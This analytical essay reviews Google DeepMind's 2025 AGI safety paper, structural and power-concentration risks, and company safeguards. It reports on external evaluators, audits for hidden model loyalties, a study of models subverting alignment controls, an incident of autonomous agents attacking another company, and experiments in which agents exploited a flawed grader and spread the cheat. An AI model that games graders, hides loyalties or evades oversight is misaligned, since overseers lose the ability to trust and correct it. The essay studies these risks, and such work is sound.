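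People might also respond faster with the help of AI. Filan asked Albanie how humans could keep up if important advances came every few days. Albanie answered that AI systems would have to do much of the safety research, and that the company would reassess the risks more and more often. He said it would have to stop if it could not be confident enough that the next step was safe.

That answer is more reassuring about misalignment than about structural risks. Researchers can run tests more often, but a country can't easily hold elections every month, and courts need time to hear both sides. Competition could also push organisations to adopt AI faster than they would like. The rule about stopping depends on whether the developer can make a strong case that its own systems are safe, and every system could pass while society fell behind.

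The two passages are therefore compatible only if adoption stays slow while research speeds up, which may well happen. However, the authors prepare for rapid acceleration because it is plausible, without waiting for proof. By the same standard, they should also prepare for the possibility that structural causes will speed up. Even if those causes stay slow, the extra time helps only if somebody starts work early enough.

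### Uncertain severity

Shah and colleagues limit the paper to severe harm, so they could fairly leave out harms below that threshold. A weaker sense of achievement at work, for example, is unfortunate but far less severe than an engineered pandemic. Their remark that structural harms "may or may not count as severe" is also fair, because the examples differ so much.

However, the remark can't justify excluding all structural risks. Uncertainty about whether a harm is severe is not evidence that it is mild, and humanity's gradual loss of control would be about as severe as a harm can get. The authors argue that severe harm from mistakes is unlikely, but they don't argue this about structural risks. They also leave the threshold for severe harm to society, so they can't easily use it to rule out a disputed case.

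The authors also don't require each example of misalignment to be severe. Their examples include biased loan decisions and models that flatter their users. In one study they describe, a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. The authors can reply that these are mild forms of a problem that could become catastrophic in a more capable system. That is a good reply, but it also applies to structural risks. A manager who lets an AI system arrange the office rota does no harm, but the same reliance on AI could be dangerous if every ministry adopted it for important decisions.

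If a structural harm does fall below the threshold, the paper's general advice is to "observe and mitigate". But monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties suit problems traceable to a particular product or event, so someone would need to look for even a mild structural harm in another way.

### Alignment as a help to governance

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope but say that alignment techniques can still help address them. If developers can align models with almost any training target, regulators can impose "fuzzy specifications", rules that people understand but can't reduce to an exact test. For example, a law might forbid AI assistants from manipulating their users. Without good alignment techniques, a company could not reliably obey such a law even if it wanted to.

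Mowshowitz agrees that alignment is necessary, but he doesn't think it is sufficient. He thinks people would first have to solve alignment and then design a stable society that was good for humans. In the comments, a lawyer who works on AI governance discussed control mechanisms, which limit and monitor what a model can do, whatever its goals are. Given the direction of regulation, especially in Europe, the lawyer expected standards for AI companies to include these mechanisms sooner than alignment, and considered this a problem.

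Better alignment can also make some structural risks worse, because it strengthens whoever controls the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this problem for AI that surpasses humans at practically all intellectual work. Such a system might take power if it had the wrong goals, but a few people could use it to dominate everyone else if it reliably served them. A dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that pursues its own aims, so the worst kinds of misuse require a fair amount of alignment.

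They argue that this trade-off is likely but not inevitable. Much depends on whose goals the system serves. A system that serves only a company's managers may ignore everyone else's interests, while one that serves everyone whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out. It also matters whether alignment is static, meaning that the system's goals match those of the people it serves at one moment, or dynamic, meaning that the match continues when those people change their minds. Dynamic alignment reduces the danger that the system will drift away from what they want, but it also lets a would-be dictator revise a plan while carrying it out.

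The flexibility that Shah and colleagues want to offer regulators has a similar drawback, since a company's leaders could use it for their own benefit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find the same problem in existing techniques. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shapes a model's behaviour using people's preferences between its answers. Developers use it to make models helpful and have them refuse dangerous requests, but a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. In constitutional AI, a related method, another AI system provides the feedback. The researchers who developed it acknowledged that the method makes it easier to train models that "behave in ways their creators intend", whatever those intentions are.

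The evidence is limited, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung looked at only a few techniques and call the question "necessarily speculative". They think some safety research avoids the problem, such as work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. They also count abuse by a system's designers as misuse, whereas the 2025 paper's definition excludes harm that the developer intends. Alignment research could therefore increase a danger that the 2025 paper has no safeguards against.

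None of this makes misaligned AI preferable, and the authors' claim that better alignment will help is modest and probably true. But that claim is a reason to do alignment research, not a reason to leave structural risks out. If work within the paper's scope can make concentrated power more dangerous, the people doing that work have a reason to consider who will control the results.

### Addressing or deferring a risk

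Shah and colleagues say the options for any risk are to address it now or defer it until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. They give other reasons for their decisions about mistakes and structural risks.

| Risk | Decision | Main ground | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and misalignment | Address now | Dangerous capabilities are foreseeable | Not applicable |
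| Goal drift | Defer | AI systems in 2025 learned too little while in use | Signs that they are getting better at learning how to learn |
| New risks from superintelligence | Defer | Nobody knows what its capabilities will be | Evidence from gradual progress in AI |
| Mistakes | Leave out | Severe harm is unlikely, and ordinary engineering helps | Nothing specified |
| Structural risks | Leave out | They need separate approaches, new norms or institutions, and political discussion | Nothing specified |

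Shah and colleagues set goal drift aside for now, but say that researchers should keep measuring how well AI systems learn new skills so that they notice when goal drift becomes more plausible. Other people can then check the decision to defer it. Mowshowitz suspected that Shah and colleagues were already wrong to think goal drift was some way off, and tests of new models could help settle the disagreement.

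The paper leaves structural risks to "future work" but doesn't name any evidence that should bring them back into scope, so the exclusion is indefinite in practice. The paper's reasons for excluding them make such evidence hard to specify. A more capable model would not make the risks less varied or the questions less political, so no advance in AI would trigger a return to the subject.

The paper could have made a stronger case for waiting. Its "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may do more harm than good, seems especially acute for structural risks, because a company that tried to reshape an economy or a culture based on a speculative theory could do a lot of damage. Deferring structural risks for this reason would have been consistent with the rest of the paper. It would also have required the authors to say what evidence they were waiting for and who should collect it.

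## Measures a developer could take alone

Power concentration offers the easiest test of the claim that a developer can do little about structural risks, because outsiders have already proposed specific measures. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended that AI companies make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. A company could do all of this without a new law or treaty. They also advised governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

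That advice mostly concerns leaders who deliberately abuse a model. A company can also gain power over people just by selling products they want, which needs different remedies. Under the 2025 paper's definitions, such commercial dominance is usually a structural risk, while deliberate abuse by a developer fits none of the four risk areas. A company could therefore follow all the advice and still do little about structural risks.

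### Models that refuse their own developer

A developer can train a model not to help anyone, including the developer itself, seize power illegitimately. The developer writes down the rule, collects examples of requests that would violate it (such as a chief executive's order to plan the arrest of a country's judges), and rewards the model for declining them.

Anthropic has included such a rule in its constitution for Claude, a document describing the conduct it wants from its Claude models. In it, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the passage.

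OpenAI gives its models less discretion. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few", but says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should follow a chain of command that consists of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how they should behave, and instructions from OpenAI, its business customers and users. When OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026, it made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Those boundaries could rule out helping with a coup, but OpenAI can change them.

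OpenAI has good reason to be cautious, because a model that judges whether its developer's orders are legitimate may judge wrongly, and much safety research aims to stop AI systems from overruling people. But refusing to take part is much less dangerous than fighting back. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine the company's legitimate decisions to shut it down or retrain it, so Claude could decline to help with a suspected coup without sabotaging anything.

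Leaders could get around a model's refusal by retraining the model, using an internal version without the rule, or splitting the plan into tasks that look harmless. Retraining still takes engineers who might object, unless AI systems do most of the engineering. The rule therefore has to cover those systems too, so that they refuse to train a more obedient successor for anyone pursuing such a plan.

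Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a comparable rule for Gemini. Its 2025 paper doesn't discuss what a model should do when the company's own leaders make a harmful request.

### Published rules

Publishing a model's rules helps outsiders notice when the model breaks them. If a company has promised that its assistant treats all politicians alike, users who catch it favouring one can point to the promise. Publication also helps employees, because an engineer ordered to train in a secret exception will know that the order contradicts what the company has told the public.

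Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents that set out how their models should behave. Google's nearest equivalent is the 2025 paper, which describes how to train a model towards intended behaviour but doesn't specify that behaviour.

A published rule doesn't prove that the company trained its models to follow it, and the rule may not apply to every model. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* covers "the models that power OpenAI's products". A chief executive planning a coup would more likely use a stronger, unreleased model. Rules about power would therefore need to cover internal models from the day anyone can use them.

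### Tests for hidden loyalties

An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty can test how the model behaves, search its training data or examine its internal activity. Testing behaviour is the easiest but can miss a rare trigger. If a model helps whoever it is secretly loyal to in only one in a million test prompts, an auditor who tries 100,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of triggering the behaviour. Access to the training data makes the search much easier, as the experiment by Samuel Marks and others suggested, and usually only the developer can grant that access.

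OpenAI has now granted some outsiders access of this kind. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo, an AI safety organisation, will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide relevant training data, records of how it intervened in training, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training).

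An auditor looking for hidden loyalties would want much the same material as Apollo, but Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, according to OpenAI's description (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That covers a loyalty added by a rogue employee but perhaps not one ordered by the chief executive, which is the same gap as in the 2025 paper. Apollo could narrow this gap by also checking whether a model favours any person or group. OpenAI has already agreed to provide access, so the extra check would add little to its burden.

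### Records, approvals and shared access

Even a model with no hidden loyalty could help a plotter who gave it direct orders. To detect this, a company can record every request to its strongest models, who made it, and what the model did. The person who made the request must not be able to delete the record, and someone who doesn't work for that person must review it.

Developers already have a reason to watch internal use closely. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that some of the worst risks arise inside a company long before it releases a model. Its example was an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. The internal monitoring that Google DeepMind's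 researchers recommend is mostly for detecting a misbehaving AI system or a thief. The same records could also reveal an executive's misuse if reviewers were allowed to investigate executives.

Requiring several people to approve sensitive uses, such as removing a model's refusals or giving it access to military software, would make abuse harder to start. Suppose one manager in five would approve an illegitimate request. If three managers must agree and each decides independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But a chief executive who appoints the three can look for people who will say yes, which removes most of the protection. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as an independent director.

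Sharing the strongest systems, as "AI-enabled coups" recommends, is another safeguard. If an independent laboratory and several public bodies could use the same model as the company's leaders, the leaders would lose much of their advantage, and others could use the model to defend themselves. But wider access also creates more opportunities for misuse. A company can reduce this risk while still sharing access by letting a few trusted institutions use the model on the company's computers, without giving them the weights. The company could then cut them off, so the arrangement protects people only if the company can't end that access suddenly.

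### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Records and approvals are more credible if outsiders can check them. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive, but evaluators can see this information and share their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they evaluate.

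Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

The first results came out on 5 November. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers to speed up. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe what was missing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that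 the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's freedom to publish that finding shows that it has some independence, although readers have to take much of the evidence on trust.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares them with METR's work at Anthropic.

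| Assessor and host | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including faster AI research | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert alignment or controls | Four months; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publication |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
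| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

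Altman had promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he also thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

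These limits matter more for abuse by leaders than for misaligned models. Evidence of a plot would probably be in messages and conversations, not in a model's test results. An employee who suspected a plot might want to tell an assessor in confidence. But according to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule may be a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but it would discourage anyone who wanted to report management.

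Some critics doubt that such assessors can restrain a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside. Gyges is right that METR, unlike a bank regulator, has no power to stop the company it assesses. But an assessor can still inform people who have such power, and METR's public disagreement over the warning threshold is hard to explain if it merely serves that company.

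### Google's nearest equivalents

Google has allowed outsiders to examine its safety practices, but it doesn't appear to have announced anything like METR's ongoing role at Anthropic. It joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would operate outside the companies' control. The assessment covered one month and addressed misaligned agents, not people who might abuse them.

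In August, Google DeepMind described another pilot in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). It runs tests in a cryptographically secure environment so that people can have more trust in the results of proprietary benchmarks. This could make test scores more reliable, but it wouldn't let anyone see how Google's executives use an unreleased model.

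Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then signed a White House accord in September that promised internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, as IANS reported in *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google and the five other signatories have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. By the January date, they also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. Their effect will depend largely on what Google's auditor is allowed to see and publish.

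The company's leaders have put more effort into a common body for the industry. In July, Hassabis proposed an American-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the proposal led to talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about testing advanced models before release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. Common standards could prevent careless companies from gaining an advantage, but Google can admit assessors of its own before those standards exist, as Anthropic did.

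Outside access also has to produce useful evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title, and Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. If Google admits a permanent team, the team's value for preventing abuse will depend on whether it is allowed to examine internal use and speak to employees privately.

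### Promises and legal structure

A company can drop almost any of these measures as freely as it adopted them. OpenAI's 2018 Charter stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to avoid uses of AGI that unduly concentrate power. Euronews (2026) compared it with the principles Altman published in April 2026, which leave more for society to work out as AI advances. The later text still opposes concentrated power, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) emphasised its opposition to a few companies holding power. The new wording on power is therefore not obviously weaker, but OpenAI did not need anyone else's consent to rewrite its principles.

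Anthropic's constitution has a similar weakness. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't say who must approve changes. He thinks it is too early to make the text hard to amend, because an early draft on such difficult questions will need correcting. That is reasonable for most of the document, but a rule that restrains the company's leaders gives little protection if they can quietly delete it. Anthropic could protect that one rule by requiring public notice and an outside body's consent before anyone weakens it. The constitution currently has little legal force, and Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as a tool for alignment, not a binding statement or a source of legal liability.

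A company's legal structure can make its promises harder to abandon. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and a trust it set up can appoint some of them. OpenAI's non-profit foundation oversees its business, and Transluce can take its complaints to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee if OpenAI's executives reject them.

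Such structures depend on people being willing to enforce them. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within days. Google DeepMind would need its parent company's agreement even to try such a structure, and its earlier bid for more independence failed.

Promises that a company can break may still be useful. Critics could compare OpenAI's November agreements with Altman's September pledge because he had made the pledge in public. If a company promised months of notice before weakening any of its safeguards, breaking that promise would itself be a warning. But a warning helps only if someone outside the company can act on it, and leaders close to seizing power would have little reason to fear bad publicity.

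### Dominance through commercial success

None of these measures does much about a company that becomes powerful by selling better products. Suppose one company's AI systems come to do 60% of a country's office work. The company's leaders have never ordered the models to help with a coup, so the models have never had to refuse an order. Auditors find no secret loyalties in the models and only paid work for willing customers in the records. The country would still depend on the company, and the government might hesitate to offend it.

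Some of the measures could even strengthen a dominant company. Customers may prefer a supplier that admits outside assessors, and small competitors may struggle to afford the same arrangements. Anthropic's redactions kept useful information from other developers, which may slow a dangerous race but also helps protect a lead. If the largest companies write the industry's safety standards, they may choose rules that are easier for them to meet than for newcomers.

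Governments usually deal with dominance through competition law. Authorities can block a merger, forbid exclusive contracts or require a dominant company to deal fairly with its rivals. A developer doesn't have those powers, but it can restrain itself by refusing exclusive contracts, licensing its technology to competitors, or taking no new customers in a sector that already depends on it.

Serious restraint would be expensive. A company with 60% of the market that limited itself to 40% would give up a third of its sales, and one strong rival might take most of them. Investors would have good reason to object. OpenAI adopted a form of financial restraint in 2019 by limiting its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, but it abandoned the limit when it restructured in 2025.

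The claim that a developer can do little alone is therefore much stronger for commercial dominance than for deliberate abuse. Even so, some forms of restraint require fairly little sacrifice. For example, a developer could let business customers move their records and custom settings to another supplier in a format that supplier can use. Customers would then depend less on the developer, provided that a good enough rival still existed.

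## Google DeepMind's work on structural risks outside the paper

Leaving structural risks out of one technical paper would matter less if another part of the company were dealing with them. Google DeepMind employs philosophers, economists and policy researchers as well as engineers, and since April 2025 they have written a good deal about how AI could change society and how large groups of AI systems behave. It matters a lot whether this work commits the company to anything, because when Google makes a commitment, it says in advance what it will do if a danger appears, and outsiders can check later whether it did. Google can learn from research and essays what ought to happen without having to act on it.

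### The Frontier Safety Framework

The firmest commitment is the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024 and has revised several times since. For each kind of danger, researchers identify how a model could contribute to severe harm and set "critical capability levels" based on what it would need to be able to do. They test new frontier models regularly, with a margin meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model reaches one, Google is supposed to protect its weights better against theft and show, before a release, that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of some models.

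The September 2025 revision set levels in five domains. The last column shows whom the safeguards mainly guard against.

| Domain | What a model at the critical level could do | Main adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with modest resources to cause severe harm | Users and thieves |
| Cyberattacks | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm | Users and thieves |
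| Harmful manipulation | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result | Users and thieves |
| AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially, or do the work of any AI research team at Google for about the same cost | Users, thieves and the model itself |
| Misalignment | Understand its situation and hide its actions well enough to undermine human control | The model itself |

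Harmful manipulation was new in that revision, and it comes closest to the harms in Section 4.4 of the 2025 paper. A model that could swing an election by talking to millions of voters might reach this level. A companion app that keeps lonely people away from their friends probably would not, because the harm to each user is mild and nobody is trying to change their beliefs about anything important.

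Google tightened the Framework again in 2026. According to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026), the company added "tracked" tiers below the critical levels for weapons and misalignment, to start watching models earlier. It also raised the security level for three types of dangerous capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the new scheme to the company's most powerful model. For weapons, it assesses the model against both the critical and tracked levels, and considers whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

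These additions refine the existing domains, and the Framework doesn't appear to have a threshold for power concentration. The nearest is the threshold for AI research. A thief who stole a model that could do the work of a whole research team might catch up with Google quickly, so Google has good reason to guard it closely. But Google would gain the same advantage from the model lawfully, and better security would preserve that lead as well as protect the public from the thief.

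Gemini 4 Argon is an example. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld the model from the public for the time being and gave only a limited group access (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). This was a sensible precaution against misuse, and it may have reduced Google's sales. It also meant that people inside Google could use a more capable model than almost anyone outside. *AI-enabled coups* had listed this kind of exclusive access as one way a company's leaders might seize power. The Framework has a way to measure how much restricting a model reduces misuse, but no way to measure the gap in access it creates between people inside the company and those outside.

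Google could use its existing format to write a threshold for a sudden seizure of power. The threshold might apply once a model can replace the engineers, security staff and officials whose cooperation a plotter would otherwise need. Google could then require outside approval for sensitive internal uses. The format suits gradual disempowerment less well, because Google would have to measure how much people rely on a model and how easily they could stop, as well as what the model can do.

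### The rules in California and the European Union

Google can rewrite the Framework, but California's SB 53 now limits its freedom to ignore it. The law, which covers frontier AI and has been in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

SB 53 does not require a developer to assess structural risks. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A slow loss of human influence would not qualify because it involves no single incident. A coup in which a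 model faithfully obeyed the company's leaders might not qualify either, because humans would be overseeing the model throughout. The 2025 paper has much the same two gaps.

Google signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole, and the Code gives concentration of power as an example.

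In Europe, Google therefore has to consider power concentration, at least as a possible risk. It keeps a lot of discretion, because the company first decides whether such a risk is serious enough to need the full assessment. Even so, the Code's drafters thought it reasonable to ask a developer to look at the problem, although solving it may take new institutions.

### Responsibility inside Google

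No single team appears to have taken over the problems the paper left to future work. Rohin Shah still led "AGI alignment and safety" when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2026, so his responsibilities broadly matched the paper's scope. Other people at Google DeepMind study parts of what the paper excluded.

The most prominent researcher in this work is Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017. In a 2020 paper, he argued that alignment is a political problem as well as a technical one, because somebody has to choose the values that AI systems follow, and people in a free society reasonably disagree about values. According to a Chinese profile, 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), he now leads research into how AGI would affect the economy, politics and social relations as a whole. He compares the change to the industrial revolution and thinks things may well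 get worse before they get better, but that AI could bring unprecedented prosperity if people handle the risks and the distribution of power well.

Gabriel's assignment is close to a definition of structural risk, so Google DeepMind has plainly given the subject some attention. The company has also added economists. In January 2026, it advertised for a Chief AGI Economist in London, as reported in Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026), and called the economy one of the "most critical and least understood" questions about a world with AGI.

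Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including those who study chemical, biological and nuclear threats, would move in September from Google DeepMind to the Google unit responsible for public policy and government relations. The move could help with structural risks, since the assessors would work alongside colleagues who talk to legislators every day. But the unit also represents Google's interests to those legislators, and assessors with unwelcome findings may feel more pressure there than they did at Google DeepMind. The specialists work on dangers the Framework already covers, and the move does not give anyone the job of assessing whether a country depends too much on Gemini.

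### An older and wider definition of alignment

Google DeepMind researchers had covered many of these problems a year before the 2025 paper, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024). It is more than 250 pages long and has over fifty authors, some of them from universities. It considers AI assistants that plan and act for their users, with chapters on emotional dependence, trust, misinformation, unequal access, employment, and what happens when many people's assistants interact. For instance, if every driver's assistant recommends the same quiet road, that road will become busy, even though each assistant was acting in its user's interest.

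The report's most useful contribution here is its definition of alignment, which Gabriel and his colleagues describe as a relationship among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense. An assistant that steers its user towards the developer's own products, against the user's interests, is therefore misaligned even if the developer trained it to do so.

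The same assistant would be aligned under the 2025 paper's definition, because it does what its developer intends. The company's researchers already had a broader definition that could cover harm by the developer, and Allan Dafoe worked on both documents. The narrower definition is easier to work with, since judging whether a model favours someone "unduly" requires a view of what is fair.

According to 虎嗅网, Google DeepMind staff use the four-party scheme to analyse how models behave, and Gabriel's work on flattery influenced Gemini's training. He described flattery as a kind of cheating for social rewards, in which a model seeking people's approval gets it the quickest way, by praising them. Research can therefore change a product without any formal commitment. It is harder to know whether it would do so where Google had a lot of money at stake, because the scheme can describe a conflict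 between Google and its users but has no rule for deciding which side should win.

Gabriel returned to the subject with co-authors in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025), a comment in *Nature*. Agents are AI systems that act with little human intervention, for example by comparing prices and completing a purchase. The article lists social coordination among the questions they raise, alongside safety and people's relationships with machines.

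### Proposals for groups of agents

Samuel Albanie had acknowledged that the 2025 paper does not deal with harm that builds up across many systems, and several of his colleagues soon took up the subject. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2025) is about markets in which AI agents buy, sell and negotiate with one another. The researchers classify these markets by whether they were designed or arose on their own, and by how easily trouble in them can spread to the human economy. They expect that, if nobody intervenes, a huge market will arise on its own, with few barriers between it and the human economy.

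They warn that under that default, a failure among the agents could spread to the wider economy, and people with better agents could get better deals from everyone else, which would increase inequality. One remedy they suggest is an auction in which everyone's agent starts with the same budget. If ten agents compete for scarce computing time with 100 credits each, a rich owner can't use his wealth to outbid the rest, although he may still have a more capable agent.

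*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) applies the idea to safety. Most safety research, including the April paper, imagines AGI as one very capable system. Tomašev and his colleagues suggest that it might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that pass tasks to one another according to their skills. Nobody would have trained the whole, so nobody would have tested it before its release. They propose several layers of protection:

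- The market itself would have barriers around it, reputations for agents and automatic brakes like those that suspend trading on a stock exchange.
- Each agent would have to meet a basic safety standard before it could take part.
- Monitors, some of them human, would watch for dangerous patterns across the whole group.
- Laws would settle who is liable and would stop any one group of agents from gaining too much control of the market.

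In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero looked more closely at what happens when an agent hands a task to another agent or to a person. They argue that the agent should hand over clear authority and responsibility along with the task, and that the parties need ways to check each other's work. Otherwise, it may be impossible to say who is responsible for a mistake in a long chain of delegation.

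Another group at Google reached a similar conclusion from the history of evolution. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow through societies of people and machines, and call the usual picture of a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong". If they are right, training one model to please one user is too narrow. They want "institutional alignment", meaning rules and checks among agents like those in organisations and markets.

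These proposals weaken the claim that neither engineers nor a single company is well placed to address structural risks. Engineers can build reputation systems and automatic brakes, and a company that runs a marketplace for agents could introduce them there without waiting for a law. But the proposals also partly support the claim, because no single company could impose a safety standard or liability rules on everyone's agents. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have promised to use any of these measures, even in its own products.

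### Cheating among agents

Experiments have since shown that groups of agents can go wrong in ways that tests of one agent would miss. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded the answers, and the trick for exploiting it spread among the others within 27 minutes. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated, although the researchers had told them not to. About a quarter reported the cheating.

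The whistleblowers are encouraging because they outnumbered the cheats by nearly two to one, which people outside the company might not have guessed. But a report is useful only if somebody reads it and acts, and in 27 minutes a human supervisor might not have opened the first one.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), an outside study, tested the spread of cheating more systematically in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests was acceptable, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had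 earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. At the 2% rate, about 5 agents in a network would cheat. If every agent had a cheating neighbour and the 44% rate still held, about 113 would. A developer who tested one agent at a time would see a rate of roughly 2% and might reasonably consider the model safe.

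The two studies are not directly comparable, since Google DeepMind's agents were instructed not to cheat and Vaid's had a reason to think they would gain by cheating. Together they make a good case that a model's behavior depends on the other agents around it. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, conclude more generally that making AI systems behave well individually isn't enough.

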